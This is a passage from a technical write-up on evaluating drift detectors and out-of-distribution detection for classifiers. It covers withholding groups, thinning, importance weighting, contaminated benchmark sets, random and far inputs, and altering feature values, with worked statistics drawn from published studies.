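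A threshold that low is weak evidence of harm. At a drift fraction of 1%, accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point, even if the forest misgrades every large loan. The threshold may also depend heavily on the amount of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between baseline and window can't exceed the drift fraction, so at 1% the test needs about 36,900 records in each sample to reach significance, even if the confidence scores of large and ordinary loans don't overlap.

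Withholding records by a selection rule doesn't necessarily cause drift. The paper says this but contradicts itself elsewhere by saying that the first four of its six types of injection, including this one, cause misclassification by definition. A decision tree splits loans at amounts within the range of its training data, so an unusually large loan ends up in the same branch as the largest loans that remained in training. The forest will grade these large loans correctly if the lender judges them by the same standards as slightly smaller ones, but probably won't if the lender applies stricter standards above the cut-off. A linear model would continue its slope beyond the cut-off, and could do better or worse on the same loans.

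The alarm may also have a cause other than the withholding, because large loans may get unusual confidence scores from any classifier, including one that trained on such loans. The tester can check this by running the same records through the deployed classifier, provided it didn't train on those records. Suppose the deployed classifier is right on 90% of ordinary loans and 80% of large ones, while the stand-in model is right on 90% and 78%. The stand-in model does 12 points worse on large loans than on ordinary ones, but the deployed classifier does 10 points worse, so withholding large loans accounts for only two of the 12 points.

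Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, made a similar comparison on five widely used tables of personal data. They trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. In the Adult dataset, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They measured relative regret, the percentage by which the model's error rate on the small group exceeded the lowest rate that the same type of model could reach there. An error rate of 22% where the lowest possible is 20% gives a regret of 10%. Regret was small on all five tables, so withholding a whole population did little harm to accuracy.

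### Exclusion and thinning

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, write the training and test data as two mixtures of the same groups:

P_train = Σ q_train(d)·P(d) and P_test = Σ q_test(d)·P(d),

where P(d) is the distribution of records in group d and q(d) is the group's share. If a group's training share is zero, the classifier has trained on nothing like it. This is complete exclusion, as in the IBM loan experiment. If the share is positive but smaller than in the test data, the group is merely rarer in training, which is called thinning here. Exclusion tests whether what the classifier learned from other groups carries over to this one. Thinning tests how well it does with few examples.

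Excluding records from training can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog" or "boat". They randomly split the original classes within each group in half, trained networks on one half, and tested them on the other. A network might train on bloodhounds and Pekinese and then have to recognise a papillon as a dog. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

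| Test | Original classes withheld from each group | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on withheld kinds | Withheld kinds, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 of 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 of 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 of 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 2 of 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

The number in each name is the number of broad classes. The network's 41.8% was still far above chance, which is about 4% with 26 classes.

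Santurkar and colleagues also checked whether people could do the task. Annotators looked at example images from two unnamed groups, then assigned new images to one of the two. They lost little accuracy on the withheld kinds, so the labels were still meaningful. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar kinds but less accurate than them on withheld ones.

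The last column of the table shows that much of the loss was repairable. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the final layer on labelled images of the withheld kinds, and accuracy rose by 17 to 35 points. The earlier layers had therefore learned features useful for kinds they had not trained on. An auditor can run the same experiment to estimate how much a team would gain by collecting some labels from a neglected group.

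The losses also depend on how the tester splits the classes. When Santurkar and colleagues withheld kinds that were far from the remaining ones in the tree of concepts, accuracy on the withheld kinds fell further than it did with a random split, while accuracy on familiar kinds stayed about the same. A report of a single exclusion result therefore needs to describe how similar the withheld records were to the rest.

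Thinning can also seriously reduce accuracy. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated four groups and changed only their proportions between training and test data. Two groups each made up 45% of the training data and the other two 5% each, while each group made up 25% of the test data. TabPFN-3, a model pretrained to work on many different tables, averaged about 66% accuracy across the groups but only about 31% on the worst one.

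The mechanism is unusually easy to inspect in TabPFN, which receives the labelled training records as context and predicts by a weighted vote among their labels. For test records from the common groups, the median weight on context records from the same group was 97%. For test records from the rare groups it was 23%, so other groups supplied most of the vote. Kim and colleagues then adjusted 0.016% of the model's parameters, which raised the rare groups' median to 56% and reduced the loss of accuracy on the worst group.

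Exclusion tests also take little compute with such models, because the tester can create a stand-in model by deleting the group's records from the context instead of retraining.

### Studying thinning on the deployed model

A tester needs a stand-in model to find out what would have happened with fewer training examples of a group. Auditors often want to know instead how the deployed classifier would perform if a group became more common among its users, which they can answer by reweighting the test records.

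Let p(x) be the distribution of the test records, q(x) the distribution the auditor wants to study, and L(x) the classifier's error rate on records with features x. Then

Σ q(x)·L(x) = Σ p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·L(x).

The left side is the error rate under the new distribution. The right side is an average over the existing test records, each weighted by its importance weight, q(x)/p(x).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test records belong to a group, and the auditor wants to know how accuracy would change if the group's share rose from 10% to 50%. Each record in the group gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556. If the classifier is right on 80% of the group and 95% of the rest, its accuracy falls from 93.5% to 87.5%.

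This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 equally weighted records, because half of it now depends on only 100 of them. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(100 × 5² + 900 × 0.556²) ≈ 1,000,000/2,778 = 360.

The standard error is therefore about 1.7 percentage points instead of 1.0. This estimate is slightly too low because the formula treats all records as equally variable, but the classifier's results vary more within the small group. Calculating the two groups' errors separately gives 2.0 points. Raising the group's share to 90% would reduce the effective sample size to about 123, and raising it to 100% would reduce it to 100, the number of group records the auditor has.

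The weights q(x)/p(x) are undefined when the rule excludes a group of records completely. If the test set contains no large loans, for example, p(x) is zero for every large loan, and there are no large loans to reweight. The tester has to measure the model's accuracy directly on the withheld records.

Liu and colleagues thinned income records from California so that people on one side of age 25 made up 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of which side that was, but the test's name, "Younger → Older", suggests that the training data were mostly from younger people. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Since each group's share changed by 60 points, the model must have been about 19 points (11.2/0.6) more accurate on the younger group than on the older one. An auditor who knew the accuracy for each age group could have predicted the drop in accuracy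 for any mix of the two.

When the shift involves many features, the tester has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to tell the two sets of records apart. If the sets are equally large and this classifier gives a record a probability π of coming from q, the record's importance weight is π/(1 − π). A record with π = 0.99 then has a weight of 99, and a few such records can dominate the result. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using weights proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which with equal samples is simply π and can't exceed 1. But the weighted records then represent the region where both distributions have data, rather than q.

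Weights based on features can also mislead if the features leave out something important. Suppose a loan application doesn't ask about employment, and self-employed applicants default more often than employees who give the same answers. Reweighting employees to match the answers of the self-employed would underestimate how often the self-employed default. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) found that, for models that don't receive group membership as an input, matching on features accounted for the difference in average loss between a subgroup and the population only when membership added no information about the label beyond the features, or when the features already revealed the group. If the tester knows who belongs to the group, weighting the group's own labelled records is safer.

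Weighting works less well for testing a detector, which needs a window of actual records. If the group has 100 records, a window made up half of group records can hold at most 200 records without duplicates. Filling a larger window with copies would cause too many alarms, because the test would count the copies as independent records.

### Choosing a rule

A rule based on one feature is the easiest to explain. *Learned drift detectors on Adult Census*, a worked example from the software company Seldon, divides the Adult records by education. The reference data include school dropouts, high-school graduates and people with bachelor's degrees, and the test data include people with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. The groups overlap deliberately, so the rule combines exclusion with thinning. The detector correctly raised no alarm on a second sample from the less educated group, then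 raised one on the more educated group. The example doesn't evaluate income predictions, so it shows only that the detector picked up the difference between the groups.

A combination of features can describe a narrower population. Liu and colleagues fitted one income model to data from California and another to data from Puerto Rico, then used a shallow decision tree to find the people for whom the two models disagreed most. One rule selected college graduates who worked at least 34.5 hours a week in fields such as business, law and education. A tester could withhold such a group, but finding it this way requires labelled records from both places. In images, the surroundings can serve as a second feature. *MetaShift* (2022) divides existing photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets by context and scores the distance between any two sets.

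A rule can also select records by time or place. *ShapShift* (2026) splits US census data by year and by state, counting Puerto Rico as a state, which gives 255 distributions for each of five prediction tasks. It compares pairs of these, such as Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017. Its models train on both members of each pair, so a tester would have to train on only one to make this an exclusion test.

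Gardner and colleagues assembled 15 such splits for tabular data, most based on a social or institutional category. The table lists eight of them and shows how the accuracy of a well-tuned tree-based model changed from familiar groups to withheld ones.

| Prediction | Rule that defines the withheld records | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
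| Repayment of a home equity loan | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Low completion rate at a college | Type of institution | −11.2 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| High blood lead in a child | Household poverty | −5.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

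These figures show how much the size of the loss can vary, but they can't show how often a selection rule causes drift, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant change in accuracy.

An auditor may also choose a group on which the classifier already does badly. Overall accuracy can hide such a group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) simulated a change in the labels of a subgroup that made up 7.8% of the data, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.5%. If this means half a percentage point and the whole loss was in the subgroup, accuracy there fell by about 6.4 points. But an auditor who compares dozens of groups and picks the worst will partly be selecting for low scores that arose by chance, so it is better to choose the group using one half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other.

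If the auditor has no particular population in mind, software can search for a difficult split. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* proposes searching for the split into training and test data that maximises the difference between the two sets in chosen summary properties. This may produce a harder test than a rule chosen by hand. However, the withheld records may have no simple description, which would make it hard to tell the system's owner which people or cases the result concerns.

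### Rules that are related to the label

Many useful rules also change the class proportions. The loan classifier from the earlier examples correctly classifies 95% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, so its accuracy is 86.4% when 15.6% of borrowers default. On a withheld group with a 30% default rate, its accuracy would be 78.5%, even if it recognised each class as well as before.

The tester can remove this effect by choosing the injected records so that 15.6% of them are defaulters. Any remaining loss must come from differences within the classes. Reporting accuracy separately for each class serves the same purpose.

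This effect seems important in the splits of Gardner and colleagues. Larger changes in class proportions tended to come with larger accuracy losses (a correlation of 0.71), and the four tasks with the largest changes are the first four in the table above. The home equity split is an obvious case, since an outside estimate of risk should be closely related to whether people repay.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, used three of the same splits but measured AUROC, which shows how well a model separates positive records from negative ones and isn't affected by class proportions alone. Across nine pretrained models, reported losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The largest was on the blood-lead split, although Gardner and colleagues had found a much larger loss of accuracy on home equity loans. The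 comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the idea that changed class proportions caused much of the home equity loss. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse on the withheld groups, but they also report slightly negative gaps, which mean that some models did slightly better.

What a rule does to the relation between features and labels depends on the information it uses. By Bayes' rule,

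P(y | x, kept) = P(y | x)·P(kept | x, y)/P(kept | x).

If the rule uses only the features x, the last two terms are equal and cancel, so P(y|x) stays the same. Splitting by age is an example, and Liu and colleagues attributed none of the 11.2-point loss to a change in P(y|x).

A rule based on something outside the features, such as a state or a hospital, can change P(y|x). When Liu and colleagues applied a California income model to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by about 10 points, but by only about two after they added English proficiency to the features. The original features had omitted something that affected income differently in the two places.

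If the rule uses only the label, removing all matching records is the same as withholding a class, and removing only some of them creates a label shift. A rule that uses both the label and the features distorts what the stand-in model learns. Suppose 20 of every 100 large loans default, and the tester withholds half of those defaulters. The remaining data contain 10 defaults among 90 large loans, so the stand-in model learns a default rate of 11% instead of 20% and underestimates the risk of large loans.

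Combined rules are still useful for finding shortcuts. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise the grass, and injecting images of cows on sand would reveal this. *ODP-Bench* (2025) suggests that such groups are also hard for software that monitors accuracy without labels. The methods it tested failed to predict accuracy when a group's attributes had a strong but misleading correlation with the class. For groups defined by class alone, which had no such correlation, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.64 to 0.79.

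### Populations outside the dataset

A selection rule lets the auditor report results for a population they can name, using real records and outcomes. For example, a lender could train a classifier without large loans, then report how accurately it graded them and how many had to arrive before the detector raised an alarm. When records are excluded from training, as when a class is withheld, the result applies to the stand-in model and only by analogy to the deployed classifier.

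A selection rule can only withhold records that are already in the data. A lender's repayment records cover only applicants who received loans, so withholding the riskiest tenth shows how a model handles the riskiest borrowers the lender accepted. It doesn't show how the model would handle rejected applicants, who may be unlike any of the accepted borrowers.

Another limitation of rules based on the classifier's own features is that they leave P(y|x) unchanged. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study by Liu and colleagues, compared 172 pairs of real distributions and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind of shift. An auditor could therefore test every feature in the table without producing the most common kind of shift in those data.

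## Adding inputs from outside the domain, and random inputs

A tester can check how a system handles inputs quite unlike the records in its dataset by taking inputs from another domain or generating them at random. Ackerman and colleagues did both. For out-of-domain inputs, they shrank CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles to the size of an MNIST digit, converted them to greyscale and fed them to digit classifiers. For random inputs, they chose the grey level of every pixel at random.

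Testing with out-of-domain or random inputs doesn't require a stand-in model. A digit classifier was never trained on photographs of frogs, for example, so the tester can send them straight to the deployed classifier. Ackerman and colleagues nevertheless reused the stand-in models from their withheld-class experiments, so their digit results are for classifiers trained on only nine of the ten digits.

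### What to measure when no answer is right

A digit classifier can't correctly label a photograph of a frog, because "frog" isn't one of its classes, or a grid of random pixels, which has no correct label. Ackerman and colleagues count every answer to such inputs as wrong, so the loss of accuracy is known in advance, as with a withheld class. The loss is the same whether the classifier labels the frog a 7 with high or low confidence, and no digit classifier could do better. It is clearer to report accuracy on the ordinary records alone and to treat it as undefined on the injected ones.

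The auditor can still record how often the detector raises an alarm at each drift fraction. The classes the classifier chooses and its confidence in them are also informative. If the system can abstain, for example by passing doubtful inputs to a person, the auditor should count how many injected and how many ordinary inputs it rejects. A common summary, called the false-acceptance rate here, is the share of foreign inputs that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs.

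Even when a system has a low false-acceptance rate, people may have to check many ordinary inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, and the system accepts 10% of the foreign inputs and rejects 5% of the ordinary ones. It then passes 585 rejected inputs to a person, and 90 of them, about 15%, are foreign.

### Are the injected inputs legal?

Ackerman and colleagues write that their first four types of injection, which include these two, ensure that all data are "legal and representative of the expected distribution". This is doubtful for both. A random grid of pixels is legal in format, since the classifier accepts it, but it doesn't look like a handwritten digit. A shrunken photograph is a real picture and might reach a digit classifier by mistake, but the test is useful only because the photograph isn't representative of the inputs the classifier expects.

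The claim is weakest for tables. Ackerman and colleagues say only that their random loans are appropriate for the domain. If they drew each column separately, most of the loans were probably impossible. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) lists ranges for one version of the LendingClub data: loans run from $1,600 to $35,000, terms are 36 or 60 months, and monthly payments run from $55.32 to $1,204.57. A $30,000 loan over 36 months at 10% interest requires payments of about $968 a month. Independent draws could pair that loan with payments of $100, so the borrower would repay only $3,600. Each value is within its column's range, but no lender would make this loan. If the tester draws payments uniformly from their range, at most one in ten will be within 5% of the correct amount.

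*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists nine such rules between columns for its version of the LendingClub data, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses ten. In the kind of system that Simonetto and colleagues describe, a monitor quarantines and rejects any record that breaks a rule. An impossible loan would never reach the classifier, and an alarm from the drift detector would only repeat the monitor's check. To avoid generating impossible loans, the tester can draw the amount, rate and term at random and calculate the payment from them.

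A record can break a rule without being artificial, however. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) notes that the LendingClub data itself contains outliers and implausible values, so the tester should find out how often ordinary records fail the same checks.

### The IBM thresholds

The table shows the detection thresholds, averaged over the stand-in models, with the range in brackets.

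| Data | Classifier | Out-of-domain photographs | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression | 8.0% (5–12%) | 9.1% (4–17%) |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 1.0% (all 1%) | 4.0% (1–21%) |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Neural network | not tested | 7.6% (7–9%) |
| Loan grades | Random forest | not tested | 1.0% (all 1%) |

The paper's summary gives 9.22% and 4.33% for random digits. These figures match the individual results only if one leaves out the classifier trained without the digit 9.

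For the neural network on digits, the average is misleading. The detector needed only 1% random images with six of the ten networks, and 2%, 3%, 8% and 21% with the others. With the network where it needed 21%, which was trained without the digit 0, the detector found photographs and the withheld zeros at 1%.

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that random input seems harder to detect than meaningful input, even when the meaningful input comes from another domain. Their results support this only for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the detector needed a slightly lower drift fraction for random images than for withheld classes (7.6% against 8.4%), and it detected random images with every model but never detected withheld cars. On the loan data, it also needed a lower drift fraction for random loans than for withheld grades (1% against 1.6%).

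Even on MNIST, the difference between random images and photographs comes from a few models. With logistic regression, it comes from two classifiers, one trained without the digit 5 and the other without the digit 8. The other eight needed an average of 7.3% for random images and 7.4% for photographs.

Ackerman and colleagues suggest that their random images may lie close to the training data, well inside the region that the classifier assigns to some digit. They did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with their description of the images, because a digit is a connected stroke on a plain background and independently chosen pixels form neither.

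If all the tests used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and windows of the same size, the network without 0 was unusual in being about as confident in its answers to noise as in its answers to digits. With some networks, the detector raised alarms at a drift fraction of 1%, where the distance can't exceed 0.01, so a distance of 0.01 was enough. With the network without 0, it still missed random images at 20%. At that fraction, the distance is a fifth of the full distance between the network's scores for random images and for digits, so the full distance must have been less than about 0.05.

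This could happen if a network gives all random images nearly the same score, because they share an average brightness and contain no shapes. Detecting them would be hard if that score happened to be close to 100%, where an accurate network also puts most real digits, and easy if it was much lower. This is a guess, but it would explain why similar networks needed anything from 1% to 21%, and an auditor can check it by plotting the scores.

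The sequential experiment also used photographs as the injected inputs, again with a network trained without 0. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm before the first photograph arrived.

| Method | Runs with an alarm before any drift |
|---|---|
| Sequential Cramér–von Mises test | 0.3% |
| Sequential Lepage test | 1.7% |
| Sequential t-test | 15.7% |
| Ordinary t-test of the first sample against each later one | 58.0% |
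| Ordinary t-test at every possible split of the data | 0.0% |

The last method avoided false alarms but detected the drift extremely late. The sequential t-test was also slower than the other two sequential methods. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that the photographs may not have changed the average confidence much, and a t-test compares only averages. The Cramér–von Mises test compares whole distributions, and the Lepage test tests for changes in both location and spread.

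### Near and far inputs

Researchers describe inputs from outside the training distribution as near or far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark for detecting them, defines near inputs as those that differ from the training data only in content, and far inputs as those that also differ obviously in style. For a digit classifier, the benchmark's near inputs include pictures of clothing on the same kind of background as the digits. The second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts MNIST digits as far inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The IBM experiment did the reverse, giving CIFAR-10 photographs to an MNIST classifier, so its photographs were far inputs too.

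Far inputs can make a detector look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared many detection scores on an ImageNet classifier. One of them, ViM, measures how much an input uses parts of the network's internal representation that ordinary images seldom use. ViM had a higher AUROC than winning-label confidence on far inputs (0.927 versus 0.852) but a lower one on near inputs (0.721 versus 0.760). A team choosing between these two scores with only far inputs would have picked the one that was worse on near inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that most test sets in the literature belong to their far group.

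Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, offer an explanation for why far inputs are easier to detect than near ones. A far input activates few of the features that the network associates with the class it predicts, so even a crude measure of how unusual an input is can detect it. A near input activates those features much as an ordinary image does. In their tests, one of the strongest existing scores wrongly accepted 25% of far inputs and 66% of near ones.

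Shin and Kim then added a signal that measures how unusual an input is within its predicted class. It improved near detection in all 126 combinations of detector and network they tried, but the gain was small for the best detectors, and far detection sometimes got worse. For the score just mentioned, near AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.811 while far AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.923. *DUO* (2026), which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator), reports an average AUROC of 0.835 on near inputs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

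The size of the gap between near and far inputs depends partly on how the benchmark's designers sort them. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted test sets by content. For ImageNet, which already covers a thousand varied classes, they sorted them by how well existing detectors did, so the near group was bound to be harder. When test sets are sorted by content, far inputs aren't always easier to detect. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, winning-label confidence reached an AUROC of 0.803 on near inputs and 0.778 on far ones.

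The best detector also changes from one dataset to another. On ImageNet, ASH, which trims the network's internal activations before scoring an input, had the highest far AUROC (0.957) among the methods that need no retraining. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.785, below the 0.907 of plain confidence. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) argues that rankings also don't carry over for zero-shot detectors, which work without training on the task's own classes.

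### Test sets that contain known classes

The nearer the inputs are to the training data, the harder it is to make sure they come from outside the domain. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers on such inputs. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% of those from Species and 41.6% of those from SSB-hard. A set of plant photographs had the lowest share, at 2.5%.

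Some of this contamination comes from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images, the known object is incidental, like a plane in a photograph of the sky.

Contamination penalises better classifiers. One image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet class, and a strong network recognised the fruit with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

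This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a detector rejects every truly foreign image and accepts 95% of the images with known objects, as it does for ordinary images. Because 59.5% of the Places images contain known objects, its measured false-acceptance rate on that set would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports 25.3% for the best of its 21 detectors on the same set. The test would therefore rank an ideal detector below one that wrongly rejects many images of known objects.

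Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement and checked each of its 5,879 images by hand. Zhang and colleagues use it in their near group for ImageNet but also include SSB-hard, and Shin and Kim use the same pair. Contamination may therefore explain some of the poor near results in both papers.

Cleaning makes a large difference to measured errors. For one strong classifier, the lowest false-acceptance rates in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* average 22.6% across eleven older test sets. On the combined cleaned samples from those sets, the lowest rate is 12.2%. But even careful checking can miss valid objects. An earlier project had marked 474 ImageNet validation images as showing none of the thousand classes. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* annotators later found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of them and could not decide about another 72.

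Contamination can also come from the detector's baseline, as when Balachandran tested a detector on memos that the baseline already contained. Balachandran's check for this fault flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Balachandran attributed that result to the difficulty of telling the two apart rather than to contamination. Public benchmarks built from separate datasets therefore seem mostly free of this fault.

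### How much a detector can know in advance

Out-of-domain inputs that resemble the domain are still hard to detect, even with clean test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that the best false-acceptance rate for the same strong classifier ranges from 1.2% on plant photographs to 65.0% on a new set of out-of-domain images that ImageNet's creators had collected by mistake.

Foreign inputs are hard to detect partly because the detector has no description of them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* showed this with eight vision–language models, which can compare an image with names of things to reject as well as names of the known classes. Without names of things to reject, the best scores had an average false-acceptance rate of 77.8%. The average fell to 58.6% with names that a language model proposed as close relatives of each known class, and to 13.8% with the correct names of the foreign objects. The models could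 distinguish most of the foreign images once they had the right names, but a team trying to detect unforeseen inputs won't have those names.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain or its internal features are unusual, which is not the same as whether the input comes from outside the domain. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it had no reason to learn what separates aeroplanes from both. In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. A detector based on the distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

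They also found that the features most useful for detecting one foreign dataset worsened detection of others. Tuning a detector on random pixels may therefore make it worse at detecting other inputs.

For the same reason, the tester should not inject kinds of input that the developers used to build or tune the detector. Zhang and colleagues kept separate categories of foreign images for training, tuning and testing. They admit that the training and test categories overlapped in the first version of OpenOOD, which turned the task into ordinary classification. Random pixels are especially prone to this problem, because adding some to the training data covers practically all the variety they have.

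### Easy inputs that detectors miss

A detector can do well on natural images and still fail on inputs that look very easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple artificial images, including black, white, grey and single-colour ones. They propose counting a set as failed if the detector's false-acceptance rate on it exceeds 10%, and reporting the number of failed sets instead of an average. With an average, perfect results on ten easy sets could hide that the detector accepts every black image.

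The failures were common and often total. With one ImageNet classifier, ViM accepted every black, white, grey and single-colour image, while winning-label confidence rejected them all. With another classifier, ViM rejected every black image but accepted every white one. ViM and two scores based on distances between features each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, even though such scores were among the best on natural images.

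Blank images can come from a broken or covered camera, so these failures matter in practice. Even an easy test is therefore worth running, because a detector that misses a black image has a definite fault that the team can fix. But the team learns little from a pass about how the detector will handle a new class that resembles an old one.

### Which real faults these injections resemble

Adding out-of-domain inputs simulates routing errors. A mailroom's software might send photographs to a program that reads handwritten digits, or a hospital system might send knee X-rays to a classifier for chest X-rays. To imitate such an error, the tester should take inputs from the queues, folders and devices that share infrastructure with the classifier. Knee X-rays are more similar to chest X-rays than pictures of frogs are, so testing the chest X-ray classifier with frog pictures would make the hospital's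 error look easier to detect than it is.

Random inputs only roughly imitate the data that broken equipment and corruption produce. A damaged file may decode into something like noise, but a failed sensor often repeats one value, and a covered camera sends black frames. In a table, corruption may scramble one field and leave the others intact. A record with random values in every column usually differs much more from normal data, so detecting it doesn't show that the system would notice a single bad field.

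Faults also tend to occur together, whereas the IBM loop scatters injected records through the window. Suppose one of 50 equally busy cameras fails, so that 2% of the combined traffic is faulty. If the distance between the two kinds of scores is 0.6, the detector needs about 25,600 records in each sample to reach its threshold. If the team monitors each camera separately, every image in the failed camera's window is faulty, and a few dozen should be enough. The auditor should therefore inject such faults by source as well as at random.

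The auditor should send all of these inputs through the whole system, including any checks before the classifier. A simple test for blank frames may reject them before they reach the drift detector. The report should count those rejections separately, because they are evidence about the input checks, not the detector.

Frog images and random pixels don't resemble gradual change, so injecting them can't show how accuracy declines under it. Ackerman and colleagues introduce drift with two gradual changes, an X-ray lamp that ages and smartphones that slowly replace older phones. In both cases the correct label remains on the classifier's list, because the ageing lamp still produces X-rays of the right body part and the new phones are still phones.

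## Changing the values of features

An ageing X-ray lamp or a general rise in wages changes the values in records that the classifier would have received anyway. A tester can imitate this by applying a function to the features of ordinary records, for example by multiplying incomes by 1.2. The tester can then send the altered records to the deployed classifier itself, rather than to a stand-in model, as long as the classifier wasn't trained on the originals.

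The same operation can often imitate either a fault in the data or a real change in the people or things the data describe.

| Operation | Fault it can imitate | Real change it can imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a column by a constant | A program records milliseconds instead of seconds | Wages rise by a fixed percentage |
| Add a constant to a column | An instrument loses its calibration | The population grows older |
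| Add random noise | An instrument becomes less precise | Incomes become more variable |
| Delete values | A sensor stops working | Applicants stop answering a question |
| Swap two columns | Someone enters values in the wrong fields | Usually none |

In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) present a software library that applies most of these operations to test data and measures the effect on a classifier. They based it on faults they had seen in practice. In one case, a programmer replaced missing ages with zero, and the model then treated those people as toddlers.

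The tester also has to decide which records to alter. Jenga can choose them independently of the data, based on the values in another column, or based on the values in the altered column itself. For example, incomes may be missing at random, missing mostly for self-employed applicants, or missing mostly when they are high. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), a paper on generating harmful error patterns, argues that real errors in tables are rarely tidy or independent, so a tester who only chooses records independently of the data may miss the patterns that matter.

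Tools define error rates differently. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration program for creating and repairing errors, defines the rate as the share of a table's cells that contain errors, while the drift fraction is a share of records. In a table with 75 columns, independent errors in 1% of the cells affect 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53%, of the records.

### Exact control over the change

The tester can control the exact size and direction of the change by altering values. For example, multiplying the incomes of a randomly chosen tenth of borrowers by 1.2 raises the average income by about 2%. It helps to state the amount of noise relative to the column's spread, because noise with a standard deviation of 5 is huge for a star rating but negligible for an income in dollars.

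Each altered record has an original, so the tester can compare the classifier's answers on the same records before and after the change. Suppose the change turns 45 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 records, with accuracies of 86% and 83%, would give a standard error of about 1.6 points.

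The disadvantage is that the altered record may be impossible, or its label may no longer be correct. Ackerman and colleagues warn about both problems, and their experiments mostly use types of injection that leave the original records unaltered or bring in other inputs.

Whether the label is still correct depends on what the change represents. If it represents a measurement fault, only the recorded value changes. Someone whose missing age is recorded as zero earns the same as before, so the label in an income dataset is still correct and the tester can measure the loss of accuracy directly. If it represents a change in the world, the person's circumstances change too, and the outcome recorded in the label might have been different.

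### One loan record

Suppose a borrower earns $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month, and pays $1,500 a month on existing debts. Their debt-to-income ratio is 30%. The tester multiplies income by 1.2, which raises it to $72,000 a year, or $6,000 a month. The correct ratio is now 25%, but the ratio column still contains 30%.

Other columns may depend on income too. At 12% interest over 36 months, the new loan costs about $498 a month. If the table records this payment as a share of income, that share has to fall from 10.0% to 8.3%.

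If the change represents a measurement fault, the borrower still earns $60,000 and the label "repaid" is still true. Whether to recalculate the ratio depends on where the fault occurs. If the fault inflates the income before the ratio is calculated, the ratio becomes 25%. If it inflates the income afterwards, or if the ratio comes from a credit bureau, the ratio stays at 30%. In that case the real fault would also produce an inconsistent record, so recalculating the ratio would make the test less realistic.

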